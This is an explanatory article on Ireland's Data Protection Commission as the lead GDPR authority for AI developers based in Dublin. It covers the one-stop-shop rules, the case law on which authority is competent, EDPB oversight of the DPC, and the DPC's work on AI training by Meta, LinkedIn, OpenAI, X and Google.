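# Ireland's Data Protection Commission as lead GDPR regulator for AI developers

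## How did one Irish authority become the lead regulator for so many AI developers?

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is Ireland's data protection authority. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect in May 2018. It handles complaints, opens formal investigations, which it calls inquiries, and can fine companies or order them to change what they do. Three commissioners head the DPC. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and €29.12 million in public funding for that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

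The DPC acts as lead authority across the EU for companies that have their main establishment in Ireland, including Meta, Google, X, OpenAI, Microsoft and Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn. This role gives the DPC more weight than its size does. When one of these companies trains an AI model on Europeans' data, it deals mainly with the DPC on data protection.

### Why data protection law covers model training

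The GDPR applies to the "processing" of "personal data", both broad terms. The glossary of the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI, defines personal data as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. Processing is doing more or less anything with that information, from collecting and storing it to erasing it. A post under someone's real name, a chat in which a user describes an illness, and the staff page of a company website are all personal data. The GDPR still covers personal data that has been put on the open web.

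AI developers handle a lot of personal data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in a notice on training data that it uses freely available web pages collected by a crawler, datasets from third parties and, in some cases, users' conversations. The company says it is not looking for information about particular people, but that some of the material will contain names, contact details and biographical details. Collecting those pages, filtering them and using them for training all count as processing under the GDPR. Whether the finished model still contains personal data is more contested, but a developer that shows it doesn't is still accountable for the collection and training.

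Responsibility falls on the controller, the company that decides why and how to process the data. The controller needs one of the six legal bases listed in the GDPR, and the two that matter most for training are consent and legitimate interests. People must give consent freely and can withdraw it. Consent is hard to get for scraped pages because the developer has no contact with most of the people who appear in them. Under legitimate interests, the controller may process data without consent if it has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and people's own interests and rights do not override it.

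When a company uses people's data on the basis of legitimate interests, they have a right to object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the controller must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them. The maximum fine for the most serious infringements is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €4 billion.

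### The one-stop-shop

Before the GDPR, each EU country had its own data protection law under a common directive, and a company active in all of them could get a different answer from each authority. The one-stop-shop was meant to fix this. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024), the mechanism's primary aim is to reduce legal uncertainty for companies and fragmentation in how authorities apply the law. (The EDPB brings together the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor.) There is also a practical argument for the mechanism, since the authority closest to the office that makes the decisions can inspect that office, question its staff, and address an order to people who can carry it out.

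Under Article 55 of the GDPR, every national authority is competent on its own territory. Article 56 overrides this for cross-border processing by giving the lead to the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment, though that authority has to cooperate with the others.

Under Article 4(23), processing is cross-border if a company has establishments in more than one member state and the processing takes place in the context of their activities. It is also cross-border if the company has a single establishment but the processing substantially affects people in more than one member state, or is likely to. Training a chatbot on the posts of users across Europe meets the definition even if the company's only European office is in Dublin.

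An establishment must involve real activity through stable arrangements, so a letterbox address is not enough. If a company has only one establishment in the EU, that one determines its lead regulator. If it has several, Article 4(16) treats its place of central administration in the EU as the main establishment, unless another EU office decides why and how to process the data and has the power to have those decisions carried out. In that case, the other office is the main establishment.

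This wording did not settle whether a European headquarters counts as a main establishment when managers in California take all the decisions about data. France's authority, the CNIL, put the question to the European Data Protection Board in October 2023. The board answered on 13 February 2024 that a central administration counts as a main establishment only if it takes the decisions on the processing in question and can have them implemented. If those powers lie outside the EU, there is no main establishment, the one-stop-shop does not apply, and any national authority may act. The board relied partly on the drafting history. The European Commission's original proposal would have given companies a main establishment even where nobody in the EU took such decisions, but the legislators deleted that passage.

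The burden of proof is on the company. Its privacy policy and internal records of processing are relevant evidence, but the authorities can check the claim and reject it. If they disagree among themselves, they can take the matter to the Board.

This test is awkward for American AI developers because much of their model development happens in the United States, and to pass, the Dublin office needs a real say over whether and how Europeans' data goes into training. But the opinion has a sizeable exception, since the Board confined it to *main* establishments and expressly left out companies with a single establishment in the EU. On the face of it, a developer with one office in Dublin could get a lead authority more easily than one with offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich.

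### The companies in Dublin

PPC Land, in *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), credits Ireland's corporate tax environment with drawing the big American platforms to Dublin. PPC Land is a trade publication critical of the DPC, but the timing fits this kind of explanation, since Google and Facebook both chose Dublin in the 2000s, long before the GDPR existed. The GDPR's one-stop-shop then gave the lead role across Europe to the authority in the country where a company had its European base, which for these companies was the DPC.

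Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, called Facebook Ireland Limited until 2022, is the controller for Facebook and Instagram. X's controller is X Internet Unlimited Company, formerly Twitter International Unlimited Company. The Data Protection Commission names this company as the subject of the inquiry into AI training that it opened in 2025. LinkedIn's controller is LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company. Microsoft names Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited as a controller for its European users, alongside the American parent.

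Google's case shows that a Dublin headquarters is not enough to make the Irish authority a company's lead regulator. On 21 January 2019 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Google €50 million for how it informed Android users and obtained their consent to personalised advertising. The CNIL held that it could act alone because Google's Irish company had no decision-making power over that processing at the time of the investigation. Google Ireland Limited became the controller for European users on 22 January, the day after the fine. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

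Anthropic appears to be in the same position as these companies, though its published documents do not quite prove it. The January 2026 version of its *Privacy Policy* lists Anthropic Ireland, Limited, with an address in Dublin, as the controller for people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland, as does the company's notice on training data. The Irish company is still listed in the newer policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, according to a comparison of the two versions by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

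Neither document names a lead authority or gives any detail on who decides what goes into training. The DPC is the lead authority if Anthropic Ireland makes those decisions and has the power to have them implemented, or if it is the company's only establishment in the EU. If the decisions are made in San Francisco and Anthropic has other EU establishments, there is no lead authority under the Board's interpretation.

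### OpenAI before and after Dublin

The change of regulator is best documented for OpenAI, because an Italian court had to rule on it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had no establishment in the EU. The GDPR still applied because it covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU. But OpenAI had no lead authority, so each national authority could act by itself.

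On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access there. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and instead ordered measures that included an information campaign in the Italian media. Other authorities were also opening cases, and that month the EDPB set up a ChatGPT taskforce so that they could exchange information. The taskforce could coordinate the national investigations but had no power to decide them.

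OpenAI incorporated OpenAI Ireland Limited on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault and six days before the Italian ban. It opened a Dublin office that September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. It then announced in its *Terms of use updates* that from 15 February 2024 the Irish company would provide ChatGPT to residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland, while UK users would stay with the American company. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) names the Irish company as controller. On 15 February 2024, the DPC formally notified OpenAI that it recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's establishment.

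ITPro interpreted the move as an effort to reduce regulatory friction. That may well be right, but no court has made a finding on OpenAI's motives, and a company of its size would eventually have needed a European base.

The GDPR has no provision on what happens to open cases when a company does this. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), if a company creates its main or only EU establishment during a case, that country's authority takes over the case as lead. The switch is possible until an authority reaches a final decision. Earlier steps stay valid, and the new lead can use the evidence that others have gathered. To guard against companies hopping between regulators, the Board required the establishment to be real, lasting and proven.

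Several authorities sent their ChatGPT files to Dublin. In May 2024, the European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce published a report of its "preliminary views". The Cross-Border Data Forum highlighted a footnote stating that pending proceedings over infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature" should go to the lead authority.

The Garante, which had served formal allegations on OpenAI on 26 January 2024, divided the case on the basis of that qualification. It sent the DPC the material on infringements it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished before 15 February, when the DPC took over. On 2 November 2024 it adopted a decision, announced that December, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering a six-month media campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had not identified a legal basis for training before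 the processing began, had given users and non-users poor information, and had no system for checking users' ages.

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, relied on only one. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost its competence when the DPC recognised the Irish establishment. The judge accepted that the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully, but held that it should have handed them over in February 2024.

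The Tribunale di Roma relied heavily on the 2019 opinion, which it treated as authoritative but not binding. The Garante pointed out that the Board had described the opinion's subject as "mainly" continuing or continuous infringements, but the court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". Its more substantial reason was that if competence depended on whether an infringement had ended, a judge would have to examine the merits to decide which authority was allowed to examine them, and a single investigation could be split between two authorities, as this one had been. The court also noted that other authorities had given up their own cases and that none of the GDPR's exceptions for purely local or urgent matters applied.

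There is no ruling on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models. The page for the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now has only a notice that the authority has "temporarily" taken the decision down.

Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) sharply criticizes the judgment, arguing that a lead authority gets its competence from a company's establishment on its territory and that OpenAI's launch conduct ended before it had an establishment in Ireland. The court explained why Italy could not act but did not show that Ireland could. If Ireland cannot, a company could launch without a European office, open one before any authority finishes its case, and leave no authority able to act on its conduct during the launch period.

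This worry is serious, though the 2019 opinion gives some reason to doubt the worst version of it. The Board wanted the new lead to take over pending cases along with their evidence, which would be pointless if the new lead could not then decide them. But the Board explained its focus on continuing infringements by assuming that an infringement has to last some time for a change of establishment to happen during it. It does not seem to have considered an infringement that has ended while the case about it is still open, such as a missed deadline for reporting a data breach in March 2023. Christakis and Monga suggest that the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice, and it is hard to see who else could settle it.

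### Where the role stops

A developer with no EU establishment has no lead authority, even if it appoints a representative in the EU, as the GDPR generally requires. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is the current example. Christakis and Monga report that about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. It has to answer each of them, as OpenAI did in 2023. On the Rome court's reasoning, it could halt all of those cases by opening a genuine office in one member state before the first decision.

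The lead role also does not extend to the AI Act, the EU's separate law on artificial intelligence. That law requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with further safety duties for the most capable models. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, wherever in Europe the developer has its headquarters. The GDPR still applies, so one training run can come under both laws. The Commission can ask whether the developer published an adequate summary of the training content, while the DPC is responsible for assessing whether the developer was allowed to use the personal data in that content.

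## How can other European authorities check or overrule the DPC?

The DPC runs the investigation and writes the decision, but it cannot settle a cross-border case alone. Article 60 of the GDPR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires it to share a draft with every national authority that has a stake in the case, for example because people in that country use the service. For Facebook, that means nearly all of them. If an authority objects and the DPC won't change the draft, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) votes and the DPC must carry out the result.

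### From inquiry to decision

During an inquiry, the DPC must exchange relevant information with the concerned authorities and send them a draft decision "without delay". The GDPR sets no specific time limit for producing the draft, so fixed deadlines start only once there is one.

The concerned authorities then have four weeks to make a relevant and reasoned objection to the draft. They must dispute either the finding on whether the company broke the law or the measures the DPC proposes, and explain the significant risk the draft poses to people's rights. An authority that doesn't object in time is treated as agreeing and is bound by the decision.

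If the DPC accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the other authorities have two weeks to object to it. If the DPC rejects the objection, or considers it irrelevant or badly reasoned, it must refer the dispute to the Board under Article 65. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority of its members, plus a second month if the matter is complex. If it hasn't decided by then, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the Chair breaks a tie. Ireland has no veto, because each member state has one vote, which Germany's federal and regional authorities have to share.

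The Board's decision binds the DPC, which has one month to adopt a final decision that follows it. The DPC, not the Board, imposes any fine, and the company must comply at all its establishments in the EU. But when a complaint is dismissed, the authority that received it adopts the decision, so someone who complained in Vienna can challenge the dismissal in an Austrian court.

### The Meta advertising decisions

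Meta's advertising cases went through all these stages. They began on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, with complaints from an Austrian Facebook user and a Belgian Instagram user, both represented by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Meta had just stopped relying on consent for most of its processing. It now argued that users entered a contract when they accepted its terms of service, and that it needed their data to perform that contract, including to show them ads based on their behaviour. Users who didn't click "I accept" lost access, which the complainants called forced consent.

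The DPC agreed with them only in part. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the DPC found in its drafts that Meta had failed to tell users clearly which legal basis it relied on for which processing, but also that Meta did not have to rely on consent and that the GDPR did not, in principle, rule out the contract basis. The DPC proposed a fine of between €28 million and €36 million for Facebook, as reported in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission increases Meta fines to €390m after European ruling* (2023), and at most €23 million for Instagram.

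The other authorities agreed with the DPC about transparency but wanted larger fines. Ten of the 47 concerned authorities objected to other parts of the drafts, above all the legal basis. They thought users had signed up for a social network, which Meta could provide without behavioural advertising. The DPC replied that users had accepted a contract for a personalised service that included advertising. But on that view, a company could justify almost any processing as part of a contract by describing its service broadly enough.

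The count of ten objectors among 47 authorities may understate how many disagreed with the DPC. noyb's *Meta Advertising Ban* (2023) says that authorities traditionally don't file an objection when several others have already raised the matter. noyb was not neutral in this case, but its explanation is plausible. One objection is enough to send a dispute to the Board, and the objectors won a majority there.

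The Board adopted its binding decisions on 5 December 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023), the Board held that behavioural advertising was not a core element of Facebook or Instagram, so Meta had processed the data without a legal basis. The Board told the DPC to add findings of that infringement and of a breach of the fairness principle, and to order Meta to comply within three months. It also told the DPC to raise the proposed fines because they were not effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

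On 31 December the DPC fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram. The total of €390 million was more than six times the maximum it had proposed. The DPC noted that the Board had rejected many of the objections, but the Board entirely rejected the DPC's position on the legal basis. AI developers mostly rely on legitimate interests rather than a contract as their legal basis for training, and the other authorities could overturn the DPC's view of that basis in the same way.

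### Can the Board order a wider investigation?

The Board went further by ordering the DPC to investigate Meta's handling of "special categories" of data and issue a new draft decision on the results, and the DPC took it to court over this. These categories, which the GDPR protects more strictly, include information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The complainants had raised the issue, but the DPC had not examined it, so the Board lacked the facts to decide whether Meta had broken those rules. The Board gave a similar order in a parallel case about WhatsApp.

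The DPC refused to include the instruction in its final decisions. It argued that the Board had no general power to supervise independent national authorities and could not order one to conduct an "open-ended and speculative investigation". In February 2023 it asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the instruction in each of the Board's three binding decisions.

The DPC lost its case against the European Data Protection Board on 29 January 2025. In *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), joined cases T-70/23, T-84/23 and T-111/23, the General Court held that the Board can order a lead authority to widen its analysis and, if necessary, its investigation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, the reasoning started from the text of Article 65, which requires the Board to decide all the matters in a relevant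 and reasoned objection. One possible objection is that a gap in the draft decision makes it impossible to tell whether the company broke the law, so the Board must be able to have that gap filled.

The judges also rejected the idea that a case can only move forward through the steps of Article 60. A lead authority can adopt a final decision on the parts it has investigated and then investigate the rest. The wording of a complaint does not limit what an authority may examine.

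On independence, the court pointed to limits on the Board's power. The Board can give orders only where there is a clearly identified shortcoming that may have significant consequences, it decides collectively, and the EU courts can review its orders. The DPC also remains free to prioritise its tasks. This seems a fair answer to the DPC's worry about open-ended orders, though much depends on how strictly courts check that the shortcoming is real. The court ordered the DPC to pay the Board's legal costs, as The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025) reported.

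The judgment matters for AI because a narrow inquiry can easily miss the hardest issues. If the DPC examined whether a developer had informed users about training but left out sensitive data, another authority could object to the omission and the Board could require the DPC to investigate it. The Board would still need a draft decision first, since Article 65 does not let it open its own inquiry.

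Companies can now also challenge the European Data Protection Board's binding decisions directly in the EU courts. The Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 10 February 2026, in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, that WhatsApp could bring such a challenge. The General Court had declared WhatsApp's action inadmissible and must now decide it on the merits, according to eucrim's *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*.

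### What other authorities can do before there is a draft

Other European authorities can object only once the DPC produces a draft decision. While an inquiry is still running, or when the DPC deals with a company through talks, as it did over Meta's AI training plans, they have to use different powers.

Mutual assistance under Article 61 is the mildest way for other authorities to check the DPC. One authority can ask another to provide information or carry out an inspection or investigation, and the other must respond within a month. It may refuse only if it lacks legal competence or if complying would break the law. If it misses that deadline, the requesting authority may take provisional measures on its own territory. The DPC received 1,015 such requests in 2025, according to its annual report. That figure covers everything from routine questions to serious disputes, so it is a better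 measure of how often authorities contact the DPC than of how often they disagree with it.

An exception in Article 56(2) of the GDPR lets an authority handle a local case itself, meaning one that relates only to an establishment in its country or substantially affects people only there (European Union, 2016). A complaint about staff records at a company's Paris office might qualify. The authority must first tell the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case. If the lead takes it, the local authority can submit its own draft decision, and the lead must take "utmost account" of that draft. Training a model on posts from all over Europe would hardly ever count as local.

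Under Article 66, a concerned authority can in exceptional circumstances bypass the normal procedure and impose measures at once, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months. Hamburg's authority did this in May 2021, when it provisionally banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, as JD Supra reported. An authority that wants final measures can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. Any authority can also go straight to the Board if it believes the competent authority has failed to act on an urgent problem. The three-month limit makes a provisional ban less effective against AI training, because a developer could wait and start training when the ban expires.

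A non-lead authority can also sue, but its power to bypass the DPC this way is limited. The Court of Justice set the limits on 15 June 2021 in *Facebook Ireland and Others* (C-645/19), which began when the Belgian authority tried to stop Facebook tracking people in Belgium. The court held that a non-lead authority may take alleged infringements in cross-border processing to its national courts only where the GDPR already gives it the power to act, as in local or urgent cases, and that it must follow the cooperation procedures. The company doesn't need an establishment in that country. The ruling preserved the one-stop-shop, but the court added that a lead authority such as the DPC cannot ignore the other authorities' views.

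### The Board's opinion on AI models

Authorities can also seek a common interpretation of the law before they disagree about a case. Under Article 64(2), any authority, the Board's Chair or the European Commission can ask the Board for an opinion on a question of general application or one with effects in several member states. The Board adopts its opinion by simple majority within eight weeks, or 14 if the subject is complex.

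The DPC used this route for AI training in September 2024. The Data Protection Commission (2024) listed the four questions it had put:

- When is an AI model anonymous?
- How can a company show that legitimate interests are a suitable legal basis for developing a model?
- How can it show the same for deploying one?
- If a developer trained a model unlawfully, what follows for its later use?

The Board answered in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024. It rejected the argument that a model can never contain personal data because it contains only numbers, since models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. This assessment must consider all the means that the developer or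 someone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer can support its claim of anonymity with evidence of how it selected and filtered the data, what privacy techniques it used in training, and how well the model resisted attacks. If the claim succeeds, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself.

The Board applied the usual three steps of legitimate interests to both development and deployment: a lawful interest, necessity and balancing. The interest must be clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to help users or improving the detection of security threats could qualify. A company that could reach the same goal with less personal data fails on necessity. The balancing depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, given factors such as whether they made the data public, their relationship with the company, and whether they know their data is online.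 Safeguards such as an unconditional opt-out before training starts or the exclusion of certain websites can tip the balance in the company's favour.

The Board distinguished three situations in which a model was trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company deploys it, authorities must assess how far the original breach affects the later use. If a different company deploys it, they should consider whether that company appropriately checked how the developer had trained the model. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not affect the lawfulness of its later operation, though the GDPR still applies to any personal data that users then enter. Authorities can also punish the original breach, including by ordering the deletion of the dataset or even the model.

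The Board did not name any model as anonymous or approve any company's balancing of interests. It left national authorities to assess both case by case, so the first assessment of the big developers in Dublin goes back to the DPC. The Board also left out several subjects, including special categories of data, which almost any large collection of web pages will contain.

An opinion from the Board is weaker than a binding decision, but the DPC can't ignore it. If an authority doesn't follow an opinion, Article 65 lets any concerned authority or the European Commission refer the matter to the Board for a binding decision. Asking for an opinion early also helped the DPC, because a shared test makes it harder for other authorities to object to the test later, though they can still object to how the DPC applies it.

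### How often it comes to a vote

Votes by the Board are rare, and it adopted no binding decisions under Articles 65 or 66 in 2024 or 2025, according to *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. The authorities' routine work grew in 2025. They recorded 414 cross-border cases, up from 350 in 2024, and started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, up from 982. Of the 2025 procedures, 572 led to final decisions.

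In 2025, 88 of the DPC's 92 provisional decisions and seven of its ten final decisions fell under the Article 60 process. The DPC also notified the other authorities of 163 complaints that had been resolved amicably. One of the final decisions, on 20 February 2025, dismissed a complaint against Microsoft's Irish company after finding no infringement. Other authorities might well contest a dismissal. Since there were no binding decisions in either year, any disagreement over this one must have ended at the drafting stage, whereas the same kind of disagreement went to a vote in the Meta cases.

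The Board interprets the absence of votes as a sign that national authorities are getting better at reaching consensus. The DPC's largest decision of 2025 supports this, since the other authorities accepted its €530 million fine against TikTok over transfers of data to China. But the DPC may also have learned from the Meta cases what its colleagues will reject, and now write its drafts accordingly. That would still be a form of control, but it would not show up in the statistics. We also cannot infer anything from the absence of votes about inquiries that have not produced a draft, where a slow lead authority would do the most harm.

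### New deadlines from April 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is meant to fix this early stage. It applies from 2 April 2027, and its investigation rules cover only complaints lodged and own-initiative investigations opened after that date. The inquiry into X's AI training that the DPC opened in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules.

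Under the new rules, the lead authority must send the other authorities a summary of the key issues within three months of confirming its competence. The summary covers the main facts, the proposed scope of the investigation and, where applicable, possible corrective measures. The other authorities normally have four weeks to comment. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a complaint-based case, the lead must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Under these rules, the Meta dispute over sensitive data would have come at the start of the case instead of after more than four years. In return, authorities mostly lose the right to object to the scope later, unless the lead fails to investigate what they agreed or important new elements emerge.

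The lead authority must submit a draft decision within 15 months, and can extend this deadline once by up to 12 months for a complex case. Straightforward cases can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. After receiving objections, the lead authority has three months to revise the draft or refer the case to the Board.

A late decision remains valid, but a court must consider missed deadlines when it judges whether an authority has failed to handle a complaint. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that had warned of a need to act can take provisional measures in its own country without having to prove urgency.

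The 15 months run from when the lead authority confirms its competence, a step that the regulation describes only for complaints. This wording leaves unclear when the period starts for an inquiry that the DPC opens on its own initiative, a gap that could matter for AI. Such inquiries also fall outside the compulsory early vote on scope.

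## What has the DPC done about AI model training?

Most of the DPC's work on AI training takes place outside formal inquiries, so it produces no draft decision for other authorities to object to. The DPC has persuaded several companies to change their plans, taken one company to court, and opened two inquiries into training, neither of which is known to have produced a decision. Every limit on training it has announced so far rests on a company's promise rather than an order.

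### Talks, inquiries and the High Court

The DPC's main tool is the supervision engagement, in which it discusses a product with a company, usually before launch. The company supplies its plans and risk assessments, and the DPC points out problems and recommends changes. In its report on AI supervision, the DPC calls this a voluntary model that lets it influence a product's design before any processing starts. But according to its annual report, the DPC started 200 of the 352 engagements in 2025 that directly concerned technology multinationals, and the companies started the rest.

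An inquiry is slower, but it can end in orders and fines. The DPC opens one under section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. It had 87 open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border. Even an order may not take effect on time. In April 2025 the DPC ordered TikTok to stop transferring European users' data to China if it did not bring the transfers into compliance within six months. TikTok appealed, and in November the High Court put the order on hold until the appeal, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers. The DPC then appealed that ruling.

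Section 134 of the same Act lets the DPC ask the High Court to order a company to suspend, restrict or stop its data processing when the DPC considers that people's rights need urgent protection. The DPC doesn't have to complete an inquiry first. It has used this power over AI once, against X in August 2024.

A company can reject a recommendation the DPC makes during supervision, but it then risks an inquiry or a court case. This risk probably explains much of the cooperation the DPC gets.

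### About 180 AI products in five years

In September 2026 the DPC published its report on supervising AI between 2021 and 2025. In that period it discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies including Airbnb, Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest, TikTok and X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The total covers much more than the training of large models, because the products included facial recognition, age checks and the systems that choose what users see in a feed, as well as large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots). Being counted in the total does not mean that the DPC cleared a product.

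According to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies when Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, spoke at a conference in Dublin in May 2026. Generative AI made up 79% of that AI-related engagement.

Most of the AI engagements ended in recommendations. Transparency was an issue in 72% of cases, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). (The article calls these cases "decisions", but supervision produces recommendations.) Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as preventing criminals from learning how to evade a fraud detection system. The DPC told companies that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand. It also criticised notices that are hard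 to find or placed in features people don't use.

The DPC's other main concern was how companies use legitimate interests as their legal basis for training. The DPC says it also secured improvements in data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than necessary, and in the protection of children.

The 72% figure doesn't mean that transparency is the most serious problem with AI. A poor privacy notice is easy to spot and fix, but a company that cannot justify using someone's data at all may have to drop part of its training set. The individual cases include both kinds of change.

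### Meta

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its LLM on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram across the EU. The DPC raised concerns and asked Meta to pause. Meta agreed in June, before the training began. The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the Board adopted that December.

Meta returned in February 2025 with updated documents. The DPC reviewed them, took feedback from other European authorities and made more recommendations. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta made these changes:

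- It updated its notices and notified all users in both 2024 and 2025.
- It made its objection form easier to use, made it work inside the apps and throughout Europe, and kept it available for more than a year.
- It gave people more notice and told them how to make all their published posts private, which would keep them out of the training data.
- It updated its protective measures, including removing identifying details, filtering the datasets and filtering what the model produces.
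- It revised its risk assessments and its written case for relying on legitimate interests. It also revised its assessment of whether training was compatible with the purposes for which it had first collected the posts.

Meta planned to start training on 27 May 2025, about 14 months after it first approached the DPC. As before, it would exclude private posts and use an adult's public posts unless that person objected or made them private. Most of the changes to the plan helped people find out about the training and opt out of it. Only the filtering and the removal of identifying details affected the data of people who took no action.

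The DPC also required Meta to report on how well its safeguards were working. In May 2025, the DPC expected this report in October. In its annual report, published in June 2026, the DPC described Meta's report as due once Meta had completed a training run with European data. The DPC did not explain the change, which makes the deadline depend on Meta's schedule. It isn't publicly known whether Meta has delivered the report.

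The DPC sometimes announces that it has received such a report. In March 2025, Meta began using facial recognition in Europe to detect scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces. The DPC required a similar evaluation of that tool, received it in August and later shared it with other authorities.

### LinkedIn

In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it planned to start training its own generative AI models on European members' data in early November. The DPC had concerns about transparency, the amount of data, sensitive data and members under 18.

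LinkedIn cut its training data more than Meta is known to have done. It used fewer kinds of personal data and took them from a shorter period. It improved the measures that keep under-18s' data out of training, and it added filters for certain pages and groups where people might share sensitive information, including trade union content. It also rewrote its notices to explain which data it would use and how members could opt out.

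The DPC required LinkedIn to submit a follow-up report within five months of the start of processing. If LinkedIn started on schedule, the report was due in early April 2026. As with Meta, it isn't publicly known whether the company met the deadline.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) said it had "not approved or found compliant" Meta's or LinkedIn's use of personal data for training. Its talks with the companies ended without a decision that their interests outweigh those of the people whose posts they use, and it can still open an inquiry. But the DPC also said LinkedIn's changes had addressed its concerns well enough that it saw no need to intervene further "at present", so LinkedIn could go ahead without a ruling that it was acting lawfully.

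### OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent

In February 2025, OpenAI told the DPC that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent in the EU. The tool carries out multi-step tasks for users, such as comparing flight prices or booking a table. This engagement concerned a finished product, not model training, but similar agents later raised questions about training too.

The DPC reviewed OpenAI's data protection impact assessment for its AI agent and asked for a technical demonstration of the underlying system, including its safeguards. It then asked for clearer information. OpenAI revised the safety and privacy section of its help article and linked to it from the screens that introduce the agent. On those screens, it also warned users to monitor the agent because it has so much authority to act for them. OpenAI launched the agent in the EU in July 2025.

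All the changes the DPC listed concerned what OpenAI told its users. The DPC had also looked at the safeguards, but it did not report asking OpenAI to change them. A smaller case in the same year had a similar outcome, with the online marketplace Etsy telling customers more clearly how long it keeps transcripts from its support chatbot.

### The court case against X

X used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a family of AI models developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. Unlike Meta, X had already started processing the posts when its dispute with the DPC escalated. According to CPO Magazine, the disputed collection began on 7 May 2024, but X did not offer an opt-out setting until 16 July, and only some users got it at first.

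The DPC brought an urgent application under section 134 after what it called extensive engagement with X. X objected that the order was "unwarranted" and singled it out (Euronews, *X suspends data processing for AI model after legal complaint*, 2024). X said it had worked openly with regulators on Grok since 2023.

The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, agreed on 8 August that the matter was urgent. She noted that X seemed to accept that extra protective measures were necessary, but had not introduced them until months after the processing started. Data that X had collected in the meantime was being used to train Grok.

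The court did not have to decide whether to grant an order, because X gave an undertaking (a formal promise). According to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), X agreed to suspend training on European users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The DPC said no lead authority had taken such court action before.

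The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that on 4 September X agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently and the court struck out the case. The DPC had obtained a lasting restriction in less than a month, far faster than an inquiry could have.

The restriction covered only posts from a period of less than three months. The DPC did not announce any requirement to delete or retrain models already trained on them, and the court did not rule on whether X had a legal basis for the training.

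### The inquiries into Google and X

The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced an inquiry into Google Ireland on 12 September 2024. The inquiry concerns PaLM 2, a language model that Google has since replaced with Gemini. The DPC is asking whether Google had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing Europeans' data to develop the model, and if so, whether it did.

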